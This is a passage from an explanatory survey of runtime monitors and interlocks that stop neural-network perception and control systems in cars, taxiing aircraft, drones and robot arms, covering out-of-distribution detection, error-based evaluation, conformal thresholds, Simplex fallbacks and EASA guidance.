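The benchmark also doesn't weight the two kinds of error by how much harm they do. If 1 input in 10,000 is foreign, as in the earlier example, a monitor with the ConvNeXt V2 rates for near pictures needlessly rejects about 770 ordinary inputs for each foreign one it catches. Even if every catch prevents an accident, the monitor is worth having at that threshold only if an accident is more than about 770 times as bad as a needless stop. That may be true for a car that can pull over safely, but it is much less clear for one that would stop in a motorway lane.

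Many of those catches might not prevent an error, since a car's object detector may cope with an unfamiliar scene. In a master's thesis carried out with Volvo, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, Chen and Wang (2025) compared feature distance with the detector's performance. In simulated street scenes, some with added noise, the detector generally located objects less accurately as feature distance grew. They did not test the monitor on a real road.

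## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

Monitors based on bounding regions, densities, uncertainty or feature distances all assume that a network is reliable on inputs like its training data and unreliable on the rest. Even a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly will stop the network needlessly on those it would have handled correctly, and will miss the network's errors on familiar inputs. Experiments since 2022 have found many inputs of both kinds.

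### Judging a monitor by the network's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the network's mistakes. They call an input out-of-model-scope if the network gives a wrong answer on it, whether or not it resembles the training data. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the right one, the scope of the model is

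D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside D_f. Two networks with the same training data make different mistakes, so they have different scopes, although the same inputs are OOD for both.

A researcher can apply this standard to existing monitors, with the same scores and test pictures, by counting an alarm as correct only when the network was wrong.

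One reason to prefer it is that nobody can say exactly where out-of-distribution inputs begin. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures by increasing amounts. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The pictures don't clearly leave the training distribution at any point, so the tester has to choose a boundary.

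The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a test mixes 1,000 original pictures with 1,000 brightened ones, and the tester calls all the brightened ones OOD. A perfect OOD detector would reject those and accept all the originals, including the 63 that the network gets wrong. The accuracy figures then imply the following:

| Brightness factor | Network errors caught | Alarms where the network was wrong |
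|---|---|---|
| 2 | 196 of 259 (76%) | 20% |
| 3 | 448 of 511 (88%) | 45% |
| 4 | 621 of 684 (91%) | 62% |

At the mildest setting, four in five of this perfect detector's alarms would interrupt a correct answer.

The error standard avoids this difficulty for most classifiers, because a label is either right or wrong. The difficulty remains in other tasks, such as steering, where a network is always off by some small angle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that the tester must choose how large an error counts as a failure. Dario and colleagues made a similar choice for their runway detector, accepting a detection only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of their combined area.

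*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an input where the network's internal response lacks the features that its output normally relies on. A monitor can check for these features during a flight, when the correct output is unknown, but a missing feature is only indirect evidence of an error.

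### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested the premise on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three of the nine had novel classes, three had covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three had images altered to fool the network. They ran all 27 pairings on two networks.

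They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true in-distribution and OOD labels. In the median novel-class test, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on covariate shifts and attacks, where it also raised many of its alarms on pictures the network had labelled correctly.

A network is always wrong about a novel class, so every error that the perfect detector missed in the novel-class tests was on an ordinary picture. The share of errors it misses therefore depends on the proportion of ordinary pictures in the test. A network with 93% accuracy makes 7 errors on 100 ordinary pictures and 100 errors on 100 novel ones, so the perfect detector misses 7 of the 107. If only 1 input in 10,000 is novel, the same network makes about 700 ordinary errors for each novel one, and the detector catches only that one. Even a network with 99.9% accuracy on ordinary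 inputs makes ten ordinary errors for each novel input at that rate. The 7% figure therefore makes OOD detection look more effective than it would be where novel inputs are rare, although errors on novel objects may well do more harm than confusing a truck with a car.

The best monitor also depends on whether monitors are judged by the network errors they catch or by the OOD inputs they catch. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including Mahalanobis distance, energy and the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. The box monitor caught the largest share of network errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. A developer who picks a monitor from an OOD ranking may therefore choose one that catches fewer errors.

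The error standard also supports the box monitor's practice of drawing boxes around only the correctly classified training examples. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but these were often outliers, and a single outlier can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving out misclassified pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

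### Materials and runways

Experiments in materials science test more directly whether errors rise on unfamiliar inputs. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained networks to predict properties of crystals, such as refractive index and stiffness, while holding one kind of material out of training, for example all carbides or all cubic crystals. They tried 264 combinations of property, network design and held-out group. The average error was higher on the held-out group in only 153 of them, and the same or lower in the other 111.

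Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors, and even the best recognised the held-out materials barely better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.531. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups could not tell their features apart. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict a material's resistance to compression from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, and so loses the chemical detail that would identify a carbide. If its predictions are just as accurate for carbides, a monitor that misses them does no harm.

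The premise held to some extent. Among the 153 combinations where the error rose, the detectors based on distance and density tended to do better when the rise was larger. For the best of them, the size of the rise accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC. But rejecting the most unfamiliar-looking materials was a poor way to remove bad predictions. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and rejecting the worst predictions first scores 1, the detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37.

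Dario, Guérin and colleagues compared a monitor that checks brightness and other image statistics with a bounding-region monitor that checks the network's internal numbers. On ordinary runway pictures, the image monitor caught errors in 4.1% of pictures and needlessly rejected 15.0%. The bounding-region monitor caught errors in 4.0% and needlessly rejected 6.6%.

With heavy artificial noise, the image check did far better. The network failed on 81.6% of the pictures, and the image check rejected every one of them. The bounding-region monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of the pictures, probably because the noise disrupted the internal numbers it uses. Dario and colleagues recommend running the image check first and the bounding-region monitor on whatever passes, though the needless rejections from both then add up.

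### What the scores measure instead

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect OOD detector. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that current scores cannot come close to one. In their view, each score measures a quantity that often accompanies unfamiliarity but is distinct from it, and they look for cases where one occurs without the other.

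In a test of feature distance, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by features that dogs share, such as fur. Because its training never rewarded a feature that separates cats from dogs, the dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and no distance measured on those features could pick the dogs out.

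To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both ordinary and foreign pictures. A real monitor has no labelled foreign pictures to learn from, so they assume that no feature-based score can avoid the oracle's remaining error. That assumption is slightly too strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might do better, although a non-linear classifier had no advantage in the materials tests. The oracle made errors on difficult foreign pictures with all four of the ImageNet networks they examined first.

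Real scores fall well short of the oracle because they give weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the foreign pictures to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions selected for one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the foreign inputs will look like cannot choose them this way.

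Output-based scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, and this can be low even for a kind of object that was absent from training. Li and colleagues tested such scores on 14 networks using three collections of unfamiliar pictures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Confidence in the top label missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures on average, and energy and two similar scores also missed more than 60%. In one example, a network trained only to separate cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

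A model can also get familiar inputs wrong. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network divides its confidence among them. The scores could barely distinguish these pictures from novel classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but by Guérin's standard it may be partly a success. A network that has to give one label to a cluttered picture is more likely to give the wrong one, so an alarm could be useful even though the picture is familiar.

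Disagreement among an ensemble's networks measures uncertainty about what the training data imply. More ordinary data reduces this uncertainty without making out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs any more familiar. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles should get worse at OOD detection as the training set grows. Their experiment replaced the ensemble with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in a network's last layer. As the training data grew, this method became worse at detecting OOD images, and its performance declined towards that of a single network.

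This result may not carry over fully to real ensembles. Enough data will determine the parameters of a single linear layer, but large networks can agree on all ordinary inputs and still differ on others. Ensembles did predict most of the failures on the snowy and dark Udacity tracks.

A density score measures how probable an input is among ordinary data, but detection depends on how much more probable it is among foreign data than among ordinary data. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct centre gives −2 and 2 the same density, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −3 fits the ordinary data much worse, but its AUROC is about 0.92 because it gives large positive numbers the lowest density. Li and colleagues found the same conflict between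 fit and detection with ImageNet features. As they deliberately worsened a density model's fit, its detection of novel classes steadily improved.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

One remedy is to include foreign pictures in the training set and teach the network to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most collections of novel classes, but accuracy on familiar objects that merely looked different fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of pictures, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly. For a car, this could mean better detection of bicycles but worse recognition of pedestrians in fog.

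They also trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" because they resemble cups, but it could not do so reliably for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method therefore depends on guessing roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

Larger pretrained networks are a more promising remedy, because training on more varied pictures gives a network more features for telling new objects apart. On a set of new classes chosen to avoid changes in appearance, a monitor using simple confidence missed 77.4% of the pictures with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2. The oracle's error stayed above 5% even with that DINOv2 network.

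The gap remains in newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses OOD pictures from ImageNet's validation set and includes DINOv3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2, in its tests. At the usual 95% threshold, every combination of detector and conventionally trained classifier accepted most of the OOD pictures.

Some apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's examples of ordinary documents included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

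The same flaw cannot explain the dog result, because that network's training set contained no dogs. Balachandran's other results support the same conclusion as those of Li and colleagues. In 19 tests without the flaw, a classifier trained on labelled examples separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it.

### Reasons to keep detecting unfamiliar inputs

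For novel classes, the OOD standard and the error standard agree on every alarm, because the network cannot be right. Much of the criticism from Guérin and colleagues therefore applies to covariate shifts, where the network may still be right. Li and colleagues would rather developers make networks cope with such shifts than detect them. They point out that designers deliberately make a network's outputs insensitive to changes in appearance, so those outputs are poorly suited to detecting such changes.

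Setting a threshold by the error standard also requires labelled errors, which developers don't have for hazards nobody has foreseen. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a developer who had examples of a hazard would normally add them to the training set. They consider generic substitutes, such as blurred pictures or pictures from other collections, but it is hard to know how well these represent the real hazard.

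The usual methods for setting a monitor's threshold can fail even with labelled errors. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds that maximised the F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 trials, the resulting monitor rejected every test input. An out-of-distribution threshold, by contrast, needs only ordinary calibration data, which any developer can collect.

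A sensible compromise is to set the threshold on ordinary data and then judge the monitor by the network's errors wherever labels exist. This would show how often the monitor rejects foggy inputs that the network can handle, and the developer would not have to predict every hazard.

### Predicting a broken safety rule

A wrong answer from a network does not always endanger the machine, so some researchers predict the danger directly. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) begin with a simulated cart that keeps a pole upright. After training the controller, they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the pole stayed up even though the cart's movements were extremely improbable compared with those in training, so a density monitor would have stopped the cart unnecessarily.

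Their own monitor requires a safety rule with a measurable margin. For a car, the rule is to stay more than c metres from every obstacle during the next five time steps, and the margin is the closest distance minus c. A separate network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five. If c is 0.3 metres and the predicted closest distance is 0.5 metres, the predicted margin is 0.2 metres. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, so it would raise one here if the allowance were 0.25 metres.

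The monitor adjusts the allowance as it runs, aiming for one that is too small in only 10% of time steps. It sets the allowance at the (1 − δ_t) quantile of past prediction errors, where δ_t starts at 0.1 and changes after every step:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + 0.005 (0.1 − e_t).

Here e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. An excess lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which tends to raise the allowance, and any other step raises δ_t by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten has an excess, wherever the data come from. The method's guarantee therefore holds for unfamiliar inputs too.

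The guarantee applies only to an average over time, so the allowance could be large enough on every quiet stretch of road and too small just before each collision. The guarantee is also weaker for short runs. Over T steps, the allowance is guaranteed to be large enough in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of them, which is about 80% for a run of 200 steps.

Lin and colleagues also retrained the prediction network on situations it had predicted badly, and kept the original version for the situations it handled well. They evaluated the monitor on two simulated cars. One was a tenth-scale racing car that steered through corridors using 21 laser distance readings, some of which they removed or made noisy. The other had learned to drive on a track with one other vehicle and was tested with up to five.

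| Test | Monitor | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 readings missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% |
| Corridor, 5 readings missing | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% |
| Corridor, noisy readings | Prediction alone | 79% | 97% |
| Corridor, noisy readings | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 79% |
| Track, up to 5 other vehicles | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% |
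| Track, up to 5 other vehicles | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% |

The full monitor missed very few violations and gave nearly the maximum five steps of warning, but on the track about four in ten of its alarms were false. Even in the familiar corridor, where the monitor had the allowance but no retraining, only 56% of its alarms were correct, though it predicted 90% of violations.

These results also depend on the monitor having error-free information about the map, the car's own state and the position of every obstacle. On a real road, much of this information comes from a perception network. If that network fails to detect a bicycle, the monitor has no distance to check and predicts that a path straight through the bicycle is safe.

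## Complete interlocks for a taxiing aircraft and a delivery drone

A complete interlock needs a source of information that keeps working when the perception network fails, and a fallback that can bring the machine to safety using only that source. Engineers have built one for taxiing aircraft and simulated one for drones.

### The Simplex arrangement

Both designs use what aerospace engineers call run-time assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, though nobody can fully verify it. When the machine gets close to danger, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. Engineers need to verify only the switch and the simple controller, because if those work, the machine stays safe whatever the advanced controller does.

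The unreliable controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and at that rate would have hit the ground in less than nine more. An automatic collision-avoidance system then took over and pulled it out of the dive. If the system had waited until the last thousand feet, no controller could have recovered the aircraft.

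The alarm therefore has to come early enough to allow for both the monitor's computing time and the time the fallback needs to finish. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, calculate how far ahead a monitor must check if it takes a reading every ε seconds and completes each check before the next reading. If the machine needs h seconds to stop, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds. For a car that needs 4 seconds to stop and a monitor that takes ten readings a second, that is 4.2 seconds.

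### A network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace and three partners fitted an interlock of this kind to Deep Taxi, Boeing's experimental system for autonomous taxiing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. Cofer (2020) describes the design in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

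The aviation software standard DO-178C requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. For ordinary software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that their tests run all of it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that neither step helps with a neural network, because a few tests will run all the code and no line or weight corresponds to a particular requirement. The engineers working on the taxiing aircraft therefore assumed that the network might misbehave and tried to make sure that it could not take the aircraft off the runway.

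Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up satellite velocity readings and is the first choice.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best recent position. It takes over only when the other two are unavailable.

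Inertial estimates are a last resort because their errors build up quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

A selector picks the monitor with the most reliable current estimate, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The manager bases this command on both the aircraft's position and where it would stop if it braked. The engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the resulting code is correct.

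The slow command reduces unnecessary halts on the runway, where another aircraft may be about to land. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, heads 7° away from the centreline and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop and drifts about 6 metres sideways. At half the speed, it needs 12.5 metres and drifts about 1.5 metres. Slowing down therefore leaves more room for a later halt, and it gives the network time to improve its estimate.

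The system also has an envelope monitor, which only controls whether the aircraft can return to normal operation after a temporary slowdown or halt. It can't stop the aircraft. This seems a good role for a component with an uncertain error rate, because a false alarm can prolong a stop but never cause one, and after a miss the position monitors can halt the aircraft again.

To test the interlock, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly. In one demonstration, the network had to steer at 4 p.m. after training only on morning images, and in another, at noon after training only on afternoon images. The interlock intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs and no error rates, so the demonstrations can't be used to estimate how often the interlock would needlessly stop a well-trained network.

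Cofer also raises the more general problem of whether engineers can define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network itself. On a runway they can, because satellites give the aircraft's position, a database holds the runway's position, and staying on the runway takes less precision than following its centreline. A car has no comparable instrument for locating pedestrians. Even on the runway, the vision monitor depends on a camera, so fog could disable the monitor and the network together.

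An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the fallback in a later demonstration of collision avoidance, which Cofer described in 2023, was a second planner. The interlock predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and chose between the neural planner's route and the backup's. Separately, a formal verification tool showed that a collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. An envelope monitor may not flag such an encounter as unusual, so checking the planned route is the better safeguard.

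### A drone that keeps a landing place in reach

Simplex works only if the fallback is still available when the monitor raises an alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this condition into the machine's ordinary planning. Their main example is a delivery drone that uses a camera and a neural network to avoid obstacles in a city. If the network fails, the drone should land, but a drone above a busy road can't just land where it is.

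The design starts from a recovery region, a set of states in which a simple rule keeps the machine safe without the network. The drone is in this region when it is on the ground, away from the road, with its motors off. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

At every step, the controller computes two plans, which must begin with the same action. The ordinary plan heads for the destination. The fallback plan must reach the recovery region within a fixed number of steps, using only instruments that don't depend on the network. It must succeed for any wind and any error in the starting position, each up to an assumed limit.

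Because the two plans share their first action, the drone always has a fallback plan when it moves. Suppose the controller computes both plans at step 10 and takes the shared first action. If the alarm comes at step 11, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan from step 10, which relies on a position estimate from before the fault. If there is no alarm, the controller computes a new pair of plans. Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine will never break its safety limits if a suitable pair exists at the start and the monitor never misses a fault.

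A fault here means the position estimate is wrong by more than the assumed limit, whether or not the image is familiar. The monitor therefore has to meet the error standard of Guérin and colleagues. The developer also has to choose the limit. A larger limit makes the drone fly more cautiously all the time, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a simplified drone whose vision system normally located it to within a 10-centimetre box and gave random positions after failing. In one test, the drone had to cross a two-metre-wide road without landing on it. It slowed down and stayed able to land on the near side until it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a landing place only after the failure came down on the road. In another test, the vision system failed during a landing. The drone aborted and flew away safely,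 while a standard MPC controller crashed.

Both tests used a perfect monitor that raised the alarm as soon as the vision system failed. A real monitor has to compute a score and raise the alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration is a way of setting the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a guaranteed limit. Suppose a developer has the scores of n ordinary runs and will accept false alarms in a share α of new ones. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the k-th, where

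k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the monitor raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds the threshold, false alarms stay at or below α.

The proof resembles the earlier calculation for box monitors. If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it exceeds the k-th calibration score is therefore at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 999 runs and α = 0.1%, k is 999, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. With only 100 runs, k would be 101, but there is no 101st score, so the developer could meet the guarantee only by switching the alarm off.

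The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution. Frames from the same drive are more alike than frames from different drives, so the developer should use one score per drive, such as the drive's highest.

The car manufacturer that tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 hours could therefore calibrate on 999 ordinary one-hour drives. But the guarantee is an average over the sets of drives that the manufacturer might have collected. For the one set it has, there is about a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1 in 1,000, and about a 5% chance that it is above 3 in 1,000. The guarantee also does not hold if conditions change, for example if the manufacturer calibrates in summer and the car drives in winter.

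Conformal calibration on ordinary runs limits a monitor's false alarm rate but not its miss rate. A useless monitor that assigned random scores would still meet the false alarm guarantee.

### Calibrating on failures

Sinha and colleagues reverse the method to limit misses. They record runs in which the perception network fails and keep the anomaly score from the first fault in each. If there are 99 such scores and the monitor raises an alarm for any score above the ninth-lowest, a new fault from the same source has a 9% chance of going undetected. They prove a slightly looser bound of δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is the chosen risk and n is the number of recorded faults. With δ at 9% and 99 faults, the bound is 10%.

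To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, this approach requires a developer to record at least 99 failures, and at least 999 for 0.1%. Developers can easily produce these failures in a simulator, but they would not want to collect them with a real aircraft.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and the test runs added conditions such as rain, snow and darkness. They counted an error of more than 7° in heading or 1.3 metres in position as a fault. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, and the fallback was braking to a stop. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

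The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. Even with misses limited to 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception was working. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft it stopped would otherwise have failed. For Dario and colleagues' runway detector, fewer than one in four rejections were warranted. But this comparison favors the taxiing monitor because its test deliberately included bad weather. At an airport where faults are rare, a larger share of its stops would be needless.

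The bound on misses holds even if the anomaly score is poor, which is reassuring because autoencoders can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs well. With a poor score, though, the monitor has to stop the aircraft more often to stay within the bound.

The more serious limitation is that new faults must come from the same source as the recorded ones. The calibration runs included rain, although the network's training data did not. If the sources differ, the proof adds a penalty, which Sinha and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tightly limit without further assumptions. The guarantee therefore does not cover a fault whose cause nobody recorded, such as oil on the lens. Their design also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, unlike the one for Deep Taxi.

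### Accumulating evidence during a run

The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM) described earlier combines evidence from successive readings, but if a machine runs long enough, ordinary noise will push the total past almost any fixed level. A developer can make false alarms rare with CUSUM, but can't limit the chance of ever having one.

A newer family of methods does limit the chance of a false alarm, by treating the monitor as a gambler. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each reading, bets part of it that the machine will depart from its expected behaviour. If the machine behaves as expected, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the monitor's wealth does not grow on average. Mathematicians call such wealth a supermartingale, or a martingale if every bet is fair. By Ville's inequality,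 the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that climbs towards a target and slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the average score is zero. If the monitor always stakes 40% of its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.9, which averages to 1. If a steeper slope makes the robot slip on half its steps, the wealth typically grows by about 8% a step and reaches 20 after roughly 40 steps. If the robot slips on 30% of its steps, the wealth takes about 600 steps to reach 20.

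Statisticians call such an alarm anytime-valid because its limit on false alarms covers the whole run, however long it lasts, even if the monitor checks for an alarm after every reading. The readings need not be independent, as long as no bet is favourable given everything observed so far.

The 2026 monitors apply this guarantee to safety certificates rather than to resemblance to the training data. A certificate is a function of the machine's state that proves some property. A barrier certificate B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B is 0.02 at the start, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%, again by Ville's inequality. But developers now often learn B from data, so it may be wrong. The machine may also change after they have checked B.

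The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when B rises more than chance would explain. A robot in an unfamiliar building would cause no alarm if B stayed within that range, but a failing motor might cause one even in a familiar building. Cao and colleagues point out that a machine can move towards danger without an alarm if its movements remain consistent with the certificate. In tests with valid certificates and a 5% limit, their adaptive betting method raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state.

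A monitor could instead bet on how highly each new input's anomaly score ranks among the calibration scores, which would test whether the input resembles the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos's driving monitor works similarly. However, a single odd but harmless scene can produce a long run of high ranks, and the monitor's wealth would grow as if each frame were new evidence.

Strict control of false alarms also makes weak problems hard to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues reduced a controller's corrections by 5%, which made its certificate invalid at every step. They tried three betting strategies, and the best raised an alarm in only 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% reduction, all three raised an alarm in every run, but their median delays ranged from about 1,300 to 2,300 readings. At the car camera's ten frames a second, that would be two to four minutes.

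### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tested their monitor on π0.5, a pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commanded direction or pushing the hand with a constant force. They ran each task with each fault from ten starting positions, which gave 180 faulty runs. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. After an alarm, the fallback set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

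The monitor raised an alarm in 76% of the faulty runs and none of the fault-free runs. Stopping at the alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. If the researchers ran each task once from each starting position, there were 30 fault-free runs, and the absence of alarms in them would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 10%.

They obtained these figures by lowering the alarm level at the start of each run, which catches problems sooner but weakens the guarantee. The alternatives they tried were a constant level and one that starts high and falls:

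| Wealth needed for an alarm | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None needed | 83 |
| 3.7 at the start, rising to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 |
| 546 at the start, falling to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The constant level led to twice as many unsafe runs as the lower starting level. Even the lower level was often too slow when the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. The monitor had not yet gathered enough evidence by then, a problem no rule that waits for evidence can fully avoid.

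The monitor gave 137 alarms in the faulty runs, although only 83 of those runs would have become unsafe. At least 54 alarms therefore stopped an arm that would have stayed in its workspace. The number of completed tasks fell only from 12 to 10, because the faults had already ruined most attempts. Unnecessary stops would matter much more with a fault that left the robot able to do its job.

Cao and colleagues mention another detector for robot policies, by Rao and colleagues, which applies CUSUM and sets its threshold using successful runs. It is closer to an envelope monitor, because successful runs define what counts as normal.

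### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA describes the document's objectives as usable but not yet definitive. One of the use cases is an experimental Boeing taxiing system that, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, would receive a taxi clearance by radio, read it back, plan a route and follow it.

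*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the certification guidance on monitoring in two points. Environmental conditions must be monitored during operation, and the system should check that they match the training distribution. The guidance relies on the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Being within the ODD is not the same as being in-distribution, although ODD is easily confused with OOD, the abbreviation for out-of-distribution.

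Ordinary instruments can do much of the first job. A clock and a visibility sensor can show that an aircraft approved for clear mornings is taxiing in evening fog, much as the switch on a press shows that the guard is open. Comparing conditions with the training distribution is harder. Even when every listed condition is normal, the camera may show something strange, such as a snowplough on the runway on a clear morning. An envelope monitor that examines the images might detect this, subject to the error rates described in earlier sections.

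Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report that, in addition to monitoring, EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain, with no critical gaps. They add that this is difficult with existing methods when the domain has many dimensions. For example, ten conditions with five levels each give nearly 10 million combinations.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that build on the earlier guidance, and opened them for three months of public comment. NASA researchers have been applying EASA's objectives to a runway-centreline network. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann combine statistical analysis during development with a monitor that runs on the aircraft.

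Cofer expected in 2023 that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could meet even the strictest assurance objectives, but that large vision networks could not yet do so. The safety argument for a camera-based system in a critical role would then have to depend mainly on the interlock around the network.

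## Two deployed systems that stopped when unsure: robotaxis in a blackout and eye screening in Thailand

The taxiing aircraft and the simulated drone could reach safety after an alarm without human help. Two systems in public use instead handed over to people when unsure, and in both cases those people were too few or too far away.

### The San Francisco blackout

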